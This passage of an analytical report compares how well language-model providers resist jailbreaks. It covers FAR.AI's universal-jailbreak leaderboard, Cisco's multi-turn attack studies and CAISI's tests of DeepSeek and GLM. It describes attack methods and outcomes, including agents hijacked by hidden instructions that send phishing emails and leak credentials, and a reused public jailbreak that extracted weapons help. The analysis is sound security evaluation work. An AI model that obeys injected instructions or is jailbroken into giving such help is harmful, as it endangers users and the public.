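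A provider can therefore use a wide margin to make up for an imprecise classifier, and narrow it as the classifier improves. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims a 60% drop in false refusals in cybersecurity, but part of this came from a policy change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The improvement in Fable 5.2, released in November, may owe more to a better classifier. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing showed 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks gave Anthropic time to build a better filter but added little lasting protection.

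Professionals who need the blocked abilities can apply to verification programmes for security and the life sciences. These programmes reduce refusals but require vetting, which will probably be easier for a researcher at a well-known institute than for an independent one.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned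 the next day.

People can reasonably disagree about how badly the safeguards failed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Anthropic had an incentive to play the matter down, but its tests are relevant to whether an attacker gained anything. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, Jacobs gives much the same sequence of events and reports that CAISI evaluated both the old and the new safeguards before the model's return.

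Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. BridgeMind, a group that benchmarks coding models, said that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return because the system kept handing tasks to the weaker model. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports the result but notes that nobody had independently verified it. Even if the drop was much smaller, the system worked less well for programmers because of a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, had given attackers nothing new.

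### Fixed costs and small providers

Most of these costs don't grow with the number of queries. A team that writes the rules, trains the classifiers and studies reported jailbreaks costs about the same whether the model has a million users or a hundred million. The defence costs F/Q + v per query, where F is the yearly fixed cost, Q is the number of queries a year and v is the cost of running the classifier on one query.

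Suppose that F is $10 million, roughly the cost of 25 people at $400,000 each, and that answering a query costs 2 cents before any safeguards. All the inputs are illustrative except the two overhead percentages, which come from Anthropic.

| Added cost per query | 1 billion queries a year | 10 million queries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programme | 1 cent | $1 |
| Classifier that adds 1% to computing | 0.02 cents | 0.02 cents |
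| Classifier that adds 23.7% to computing | 0.47 cents | 0.47 cents |

The same programme raises the cost per query by half for the large provider and about fiftyfold for the small one. The small provider can't charge a dollar for a 2-cent answer, so it will run a much smaller programme or none.

Research into cheaper classifiers also benefits the large provider more. Cutting the overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves the large provider about $4.5 million a year, enough to pay for a good part of the team that did the research, while the small provider saves about $45,000.

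Small providers often sell small models, so even the running cost of a classifier is a larger share of their total. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter classifier that screens all traffic adds about 15% to the cost of running a 27-billion-parameter model, but 100% to the cost of running a model its own size. If a probe escalates only 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, those figures fall to about 0.8% and 5.5%. An extra 5.5% is affordable, but well above the 1% that Anthropic reports.

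However, a small provider doesn't have to repeat Anthropic's research, because the papers give the training formulas, the averaging window and the weights for combining the scores, and Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions. Training a probe takes little computing. Providers could also share an open classifier that one organisation trains and maintains. If a hundred companies with 10 million queries each split the $10 million programme, each would pay 1 cent per query, the same as the giant.

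That reply is right about the first build, which makes cost a poor excuse for having no filter at all. It is less persuasive about upkeep. Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security reasons, and a probe has to be retrained for every new model because it depends on that model's activations. Attackers can also practise on a copy of an open classifier without risking an account, and a jailbreak that beats it may work against every company that uses it. Cunningham and colleagues recommend that human testers regularly attack even a finished system, since automated tests can miss what people find. A shared organisation could pay for some of that testing, but each provider would still need someone to install the updates, check that they work with its own software, and respond to unusual activity on customers' accounts.

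## FAR.AI's comparison of closed frontier models

In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked the flagship models of four large American companies. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the models from Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI, which makes Grok), and none for Anthropic's or OpenAI's. FAR.AI argues that such a gap results from the companies' choices. A small provider can fairly say that a full defence programme would cost too much per query, but Google and SpaceXAI can't. The results show convincingly that these two companies had failed to stop well-known kinds of attack, but they don't show how many false refusals a better defence would have caused.

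### 1,500 attacks on 360 requests

For the study, Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack combined several techniques, which made more than 100 million combinations possible. A program picked 1,000 of them at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any one model.

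The team sent the attacks directly to each provider's API, the interface through which other software uses a model. Most models ran at a high reasoning setting, which usually makes them harder to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium setting in the first stage, so they had less of this protection than the other two.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 each for chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical requests, reviewed by outside specialists, that would be dangerous to answer whatever the asker's purpose. The other half stated a harmful aim openly. An attack had to work on both kinds to score well, so one that only hid the user's intention would not have been enough.

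The models refused almost all of these 360 requests when the team sent them without a jailbreak, even with ten tries at each. Fable 5 answered none, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15, including seven of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million attempts across the four models, so the team used a three-stage filter. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, it tried the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. An attack could pass in one domain and fail in another. The first stage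 probably removed few effective attacks, because one that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing it.

### Two models with hundreds of jailbreaks, two with none

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | FAR.AI's cost per jailbreak (random search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
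| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200 |

About 6% of random attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and about 1.8% were against Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the expert's attacks, the shares were 77% and 46%. The expert's experience therefore made a large difference, though the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Across the ten combinations of model and domain, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a rank correlation of 0.93. A company could use a cheap random search to find the domains it defends worst before paying for experts.

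The team had also tested the previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks for them either, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's good results don't depend on a single release.

The study found that no attack worked reliably on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), goes further, claiming in a subheading that the two models "did not fail once". But the study doesn't count an attack as universal if it works on half of a domain's requests, and by the study's own grading GPT-5.6 Sol answered one hacking request with no jailbreak.

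### Where the dollar figures come from

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and if many of the jailbreaks are near-copies, the average understates the cost of breaking a model.

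The estimate explained in the first section is for a thrifty attacker and corrects for near-copies. Across domains, it ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing. The two methods can give very different costs. For hacking with Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24, while the thrifty attacker would pay about $206.

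FAR.AI couldn't calculate an average for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no jailbreaks to divide by. Finding none in 1,000 attempts doesn't prove that none exist, either. Suppose that a share p of all the combinations is universal. The probability that 1,000 random picks all miss is

(1 − p)^1000.

For p = 0.3% this probability is about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the results can't rule out a rate as high as 0.3%. This follows a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n failures and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would try about 333 combinations on average before finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI uses this rate to calculate its bound of about $14,200. If the true rate is lower, the average cost is higher, and if the pool contains no universal jailbreak, the attacker could keep spending without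 ever finding one.

The bound still allows for 300,000 universal jailbreaks, which is 0.3% of the 100 million combinations. It also applies only to the average attacker, and at that rate about one in four attackers would succeed within their first hundred combinations. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. They also give the same figure for every model and domain where they found no universal jailbreak, although the providers charge different prices, so the figure doesn't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better defended.

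FAR.AI bases its claim of a gap of "more than a hundredfold" on Grok's $58 and the bound, which is about 245 times as high. For Gemini the ratio is about 50. Both ratios mix a simple average with a figure from the statistical model. If the attacker skips the quick first screen and tests every combination in full, Gemini's median cost rises to $3,300, and the bound is only about four times that. The models stay in the same order under all these changes, so their order is more reliable than the size of the gap.

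### Biology and everything else

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found at least one in each of the other four domains.

SpaceXAI's defence against biological misuse seems to be recent. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 was no better protected in the other four domains. In each, it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and the random search found more on it overall.

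A side test suggests how it did this. The team sent the 360 requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's service rejected them before the model produced any text. The percentages below combine the technical and openly harmful requests and exclude refusals that the model wrote itself.

| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
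| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hacking | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

All four companies evidently run a filter for biology. Google and SpaceXAI blocked no hacking or explosives requests at this point, so they had either not built filters for those domains or not switched them on. Since both companies can build a filter for biology, a lack of technical skill is a poor explanation. They may have considered biology the most dangerous domain, or worried about false refusals for security professionals, though that worry is a less convincing reason not to filter requests about nuclear weapons.

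Blocking plain requests doesn't guarantee protection against jailbreaks. SpaceXAI's service rejected 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain for the thrifty attacker to jailbreak on Grok 4.5. OpenAI's service rejected almost none of them, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for chemistry on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's own refusals or a later safeguard must have stopped the chemistry attacks on that model.

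### Adaptive attackers, missed jailbreaks and hidden costs

All 1,500 attacks were fixed scripts. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods work better against the most robust models. FAR.AI's attacks didn't produce a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts had found one for hacking, though perhaps against weaker safeguards. The tests therefore show only that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist attacks that don't adapt.

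A US government test suggests that some attacks need little adaptation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four chatbots first refused and then gave the testers information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to rank the providers, and the testers didn't need a universal jailbreak. But the results are a reason not to read FAR.AI's zeros as proof that Claude and ChatGPT never help an attacker.

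FAR.AI's count is also too low for the models that failed. FAR.AI used automated graders to decide which answers were harmful enough to count as jailbreaks, and its red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand to check the graders. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks, but they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%.

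The graders did worst in biology, where they missed a third of the real jailbreaks in the sample. At that rate, even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average and fail. Ten biology jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread quite that evenly. Still, some of the models' apparent strength in biology may come from grading errors. The ranking is much more reliable, because the human labellers found no real jailbreaks in 200 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and no plausible error rate would make a model with hundreds of universal jailbreaks equal to one with none.

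The study also didn't check whether answers were correct, and a jailbreak may make a model's answers worse, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that the effect disappears in more capable models, and they doubt that it could change their ranking. They seem right about the ranking, but the study doesn't show how much a real attacker would gain from any of the 448 jailbreaks for Grok.

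The dollar figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and they don't include the effect of account monitoring. The true cost could be much higher at a provider that quickly bans anyone who sends thousands of requests about weapons.

### Cisco's longer conversations

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tests some of the adaptation that FAR.AI left out. It compares 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using both single messages and conversations in which the attacker keeps trying after a refusal. The study used about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

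| Model | Attack success rate, single message | Attack success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | About 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | More than 54 points lower than in conversation | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | 7.89% |

Cisco tested older models than FAR.AI did, but the four companies in both studies fall into the same two groups, so FAR.AI's ranking is less likely to depend on its choice of attacks. Cisco's results also show that a low success rate for single-message attacks can mislead a buyer. GPT-5.4 looked almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 until the attackers could continue the conversation, and then they succeeded more than twice as often.

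All three Amazon Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages. This is odd, since an attacker in a conversation could begin with the single message that works. The two tests probably used different attacks or requests, so we shouldn't attribute the difference between the columns to the extra turns alone. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in conversation, about three percentage points below Claude Opus 4.5, but with roughly a hundred conversations per model, that gap could easily be chance.

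Cisco found that turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of conversational attacks by 44.83 percentage points, to about 43%. The model was otherwise the same, so the provider or deployer could have had much of this protection by paying for the extra computing. According to Help Net Security, reasoning is off by default, and Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model documentation that mentioned such an effect. Reasoning helped little in the Gray Swan competition, so the benefit evidently depends on the model or the attack. FAR.AI still found 448 universal jailbreaks when it ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

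Cisco sells AI security products, so it gains if customers conclude that a provider's own safeguards aren't enough. Its finding that every model failed some of the time fits that interest. But selling these products gives Cisco no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Google, so its comparison between companies is easier to trust than its broader warning about all the models.

### Models released since July

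FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release. In the meantime, other rankings of newer models are mixed. The security company F5 ranks models every month. In its August edition, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. On F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranked third, above Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

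If F5's scores measure something similar to what FAR.AI measured, SpaceXAI closed most of the gap within months, which would support the view that weak defences are quick to fix. But the rank alone doesn't show how Grok 4.7 handles requests about weapons, and F5 has a commercial interest similar to Cisco's.

Google's newer models do well on a different kind of attack. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon had the best result for agent hijacking. Attackers with 15 tries succeeded against it 2.3% of the time. This makes it hard to argue that Google lacks people who can build good defences, but it doesn't show that Google has fixed the jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because resisting hidden instructions and refusing a malicious user are different tasks. Gray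 Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, as AISI's experts had found in manual testing.

### The Minimal Standard

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can reliably get usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard covers only fixed attacks, and FAR.AI stresses that a model can meet it and still be insecure. If a model fails, its provider hasn't stopped attacks that competitors already stop.

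Timm and colleagues recommend several safeguards for meeting the standard. Besides filtering inputs and outputs, providers can monitor the model's activations, as Anthropic does, or its reasoning. The reasoning may reveal a harmful plan in plain language even when the final answer is in code. Providers can also train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They should test combinations of attacks too, because a model that resists two techniques separately may fail when an attacker uses them together.

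FAR.AI wants governments to be able to require the standard when they buy AI systems, and to use it to decide which models need closer testing. The argument for requiring it is that the remedies already exist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, was pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

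Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google uses several layers of protection and keeps improving them. FAR.AI had sent its findings to all four companies before publication. SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

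Shah is right that a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure their severity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, released a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards, as Business Standard's *Explained* reports. But severity is a weak defence for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because each of its 249 jailbreaks got specific, relevant answers to at least three quarters of a domain's requests, and the other two companies had stopped the same attacks.

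Lack of time is a better excuse for weak defences than lack of money or skill, since the strongest defences took more than a year to develop. This may explain some of SpaceXAI's results, but it explains less of Google's. Anthropic had publicly described its classifiers in early 2025, and Google had long had the staff and computing power to build its own, so its late start was also a choice.

Anthropic and OpenAI may also have had an advantage in this test. FAR.AI had helped Anthropic by attacking its classifiers, so Anthropic may have trained its defences on similar attacks. That would be a legitimate benefit of listening to outside testers, but the gap might be smaller against attacks that no company had seen.

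The larger gap in FAR.AI's argument is that its leaderboard doesn't measure false refusals, so a model that refused everything would share first place. The team tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, before Anthropic relaxed a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, so the results don't show whether the model stayed as robust afterwards. Google and SpaceXAI may have been unwilling to spend money on defence, or unwilling to turn away customers as Anthropic did. To distinguish between these explanations, FAR.AI would have to send each model harmless questions from biologists and security staff alongside the 360 harmful ones.

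## US government tests of DeepSeek and GLM

FAR.AI's leaderboard covered closed models from four American companies. CAISI, the US government centre that ran the hijacking experiments in the first section, has compared American models with Chinese open-weight models, which many businesses choose partly because they cost less to use. In 2025, it found models from DeepSeek far easier to jailbreak and hijack than the American ones. By mid-2026, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, resisted hijacking much better, though it still gave help that the most careful American providers try to block.

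### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, and the other six covered areas such as security and political censorship.

In the jailbreak test, CAISI's staff sent overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them and the US reference models with 8%, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models, on requests for help with activities such as phishing and malware. The 94%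 falls just below TechRepublic's range for DeepSeek, so the ranges may cover a different set of requests, but the gap exceeds 80 percentage points in both sources.

In the hijacking test, agents worked on ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and encountered malicious instructions meant to divert them. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login credentials. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those running on the frontier US models.

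The ratio of 12 describes a nontrivial risk because the underlying rates weren't tiny. TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. The first pair gives a ratio of about nine and the second has no finite ratio, so the average of 12 depends heavily on which models and tasks CAISI included.

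By CAISI's figures, GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average, so DeepSeek's customers weren't saving money in exchange for weaker security. Yet downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Some users probably wanted weights they could run privately, and others may not have known how easily the models failed.

### DeepSeek's hosted filters

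CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without any filters that the company puts around its own service. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a newsletter article about tests at the China Media Project, found a jailbreak rate in DeepSeek's technical papers up to three times as high as for equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claims to have dealt with the problem through a "risk control system" around its service. If that system works, the 94% applies to private copies of the model but not to DeepSeek's website.

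The system doesn't seem to work well. Researchers at the China Media Project used a simple, years-old type of jailbreak on the website and got instructions for making weapons and poisons in about five minutes. OpenAI closed their accounts after they tried one of the same prompts on ChatGPT. This was an informal test, but FAR.AI later got a similar result with a more systematic one.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every harmful request they sent without a jailbreak. With three jailbreaks, they got harmful answers to 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking and terrorism. One of the three had appeared on social media as a jailbreak for the previous model, V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of requests and took about 15 minutes of effort.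 The other two took roughly 45 and 150 minutes and had success rates of 99.6%. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have filtered it out. Struppek and colleagues stress that nobody can patch downloaded copies, but that doesn't explain a failure on the API. The high cost per query that a small provider faces for a full defence programme doesn't excuse it either, since a filter for one known attack costs very little. Such a filter wouldn't have protected the model for long, because attackers would have reworded the jailbreak. Still, its absence suggests that DeepSeek wasn't tracking public jailbreaks of its own products or wasn't acting on them.

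The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Beijing developer Moonshot AI have said they regularly test their systems and update safeguards. Neither those three companies nor Z.ai answered Reuters' questions for the article, which was about deceptive behaviour by agents. A published jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's next flagship, which is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance.

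CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 covers only capability and cost, so it can't be used to confirm FAR.AI's result. CAISI (2026) estimated in April that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. By then DeepSeek's customers often saved money, unlike in the 2025 comparison. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it also published no results on jailbreaks or hijacking, only on capability and censorship.

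### The tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI evaluated security again in July 2026, this time for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released on 16 June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the results on safeguards and security as mixed.

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with public attacks | Chose the best of 31 attacks for each model and situation | No attack succeeded |
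| Hijacking with an automated search | Developed attacks tailored to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than closed US models |
| Malicious hacking requests | Sent 30 requests, alone and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without the jailbreak |
| Exploit development | Set 10 long tasks with no stated malicious purpose | Refused none |
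| Sensitive biology questions | Sent a private set of questions, alone and with public jailbreaks | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but many more than US models |

The hijacking test placed each agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI combined four attacker goals with three places to hide the attacker's instructions, which gave 12 situations. For each situation and model, it tried the attacks on practice scenarios, then measured the success rate of the best one on new scenarios. CAISI used the best attack because a real attacker would also use whatever works best against the target. Using new scenarios kept chance successes in practice from inflating the success rate.

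GLM-5.2's perfect score is impressive under those conditions, but it may partly reflect training on the attacks, which were public. The automated search is a better test of unfamiliar attacks because it kept trying new ones on each model and tracked how well the best one so far worked. In that test, GLM-5.2 ranked between the other open-weight models and the closed US models. But the search used only one attacker goal and one place to hide the attack, repeated five times, so the ranking might differ for other kinds of hijacking.

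In the hacking test, every request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI recorded whether the model complied and how many relevant keywords each answer contained, since an answer can comply without being useful. Even the best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so an attacker would have gained little from the public jailbreaks CAISI tried on it. The jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, stayed almost as capable as before.

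The exploit-development test involved no such declaration of intent. The model received a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. It had up to 300 messages to write the most powerful exploit it could. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks. By the same reasoning as FAR.AI's bound, this result is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%, but the model clearly doesn't refuse this kind of work as a rule.

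It is debatable whether GLM-5.2 should have refused to write exploits. Security staff write them to find out which flaws need urgent repair, but criminals need the same exploits and have no reason to announce their purpose. GLM-5.2's refusals mostly stop people who say they mean harm.

Hackers seem to have had little trouble getting GLM-5.2 to help them. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that people in Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak for hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Forum discussions aren't a measurement, but CAISI's result doesn't rule out what they describe, because CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and the forums may have had others. Some hackers may also have needed only to leave their malicious purpose out of the request.

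### Filters on one side only

These safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2 with the US models on unequal terms. CAISI tested Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with the developers' classifiers switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, rather than through Z.ai's API. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Chinese companies' APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

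This is the right comparison for a business that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself, because the model would come without filters there too. Anyone who hosts the model can also remove its refusals, which the next section covers. But CAISI's test doesn't show what a customer of Z.ai's own service would get, or how well each company trained its model to refuse.

The missing filters probably matter most for biology. In FAR.AI's side test of plain requests, all four American companies' services rejected at least 82% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything. If GPT-5.5 and the Claude Opus models had similar filters, much of the gap in CAISI's biology results comes from only one side having a filter. CAISI could have separated the effect of filters from that of training, because it measured capability on versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without these filters. Running the biology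 questions on those versions as well would show how much of the gap comes from training.

Filters are a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek's 94% in 2025, because gpt-oss, one of the American models in that evaluation, is also open-weight. If its result falls within the 5% to 12% that TechRepublic gives for the US models, refusal training alone can make a model resist the jailbreaks that almost always worked on DeepSeek. FAR.AI's attacks succeeded through DeepSeek's official API, which also suggests that CAISI would have found serious weaknesses with the hosted filters in place.

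### Which American models, and whose agency

In both the 2025 evaluation and the 2026 safeguard tests, the only American models CAISI tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that did best on FAR.AI's leaderboard. If CAISI had included models from Google and SpaceXAI, the gap between the countries would probably have been smaller. Its results compare two relatively careful American companies with several Chinese ones, a narrower comparison than headlines about "U.S. models" suggest.

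CAISI has also helped those American companies improve. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT agent, and that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in it. CAISI's team combined them with agent hijacking to build an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. By cooperating, OpenAI got free expert testing from the agency that later published a comparison including its models. Chinese developers are unlikely to get the same help.

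The agency's political role is another reason for caution. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and that the 2025 report called them "adversary AI". In NIST's press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says the report shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." His statement is as much a trade argument as a security finding, since American models can also be badly defended.

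The mandate probably affects which models CAISI tests and how the government presents the results more than it affects the measurements. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers, including V4's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. For V4, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. AISI independently found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, which matches CAISI's estimate of the model's hacking ability. The 2026 hijacking and safeguard results have no such outside check. The exploit-development tasks come from a public benchmark, but CAISI keeps its test sets for hijacking, malicious hacking requests and biology private. This makes them harder to train against, but Z.ai also can't rerun them to dispute a result.

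### Cisco's study of eight open-weight models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco's study of open-weight models, includes American, Chinese and French developers, so it gives a better idea of whether nationality matters. The researchers sent each of eight models 1,024 single prompts and also attacked it in longer conversations. The prompts covered 102 kinds of threat, from malicious code to misinformation, a much broader range than FAR.AI's requests about weapons and hacking.

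| Model | Country | Attack success rate, single message | Attack success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | France | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | US | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | China | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | US | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | US | 6.35% | 39.66% |
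| Google Gemma 3-1B | US | 15.33% | 25.86% |

In conversation, attackers succeeded 26% to 87% of the time against the American models and 48% to 86% of the time against the Chinese ones. Meta's model did worse than DeepSeek's, and Z.ai's did better than Microsoft's, so a buyer can infer little about a model's robustness from its country. The comparison between DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b is also fairer than CAISI's, because both models are open-weight. Attackers succeeded against DeepSeek about twice as often in conversation and almost three times as often with single messages. That difference is large, but much smaller than the 94% against 8% that CAISI found.

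Chang and colleagues connect the results to each developer's stated priorities. Meta tells developers that they can tailor safety to their own product, and Mistral warns that its model has no moderation mechanisms. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security in the technical reports for these models. Google and OpenAI did, and their models had the lowest attack success rates in conversation. Those rates averaged 86% for the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral models, compared with 51% for the other five.

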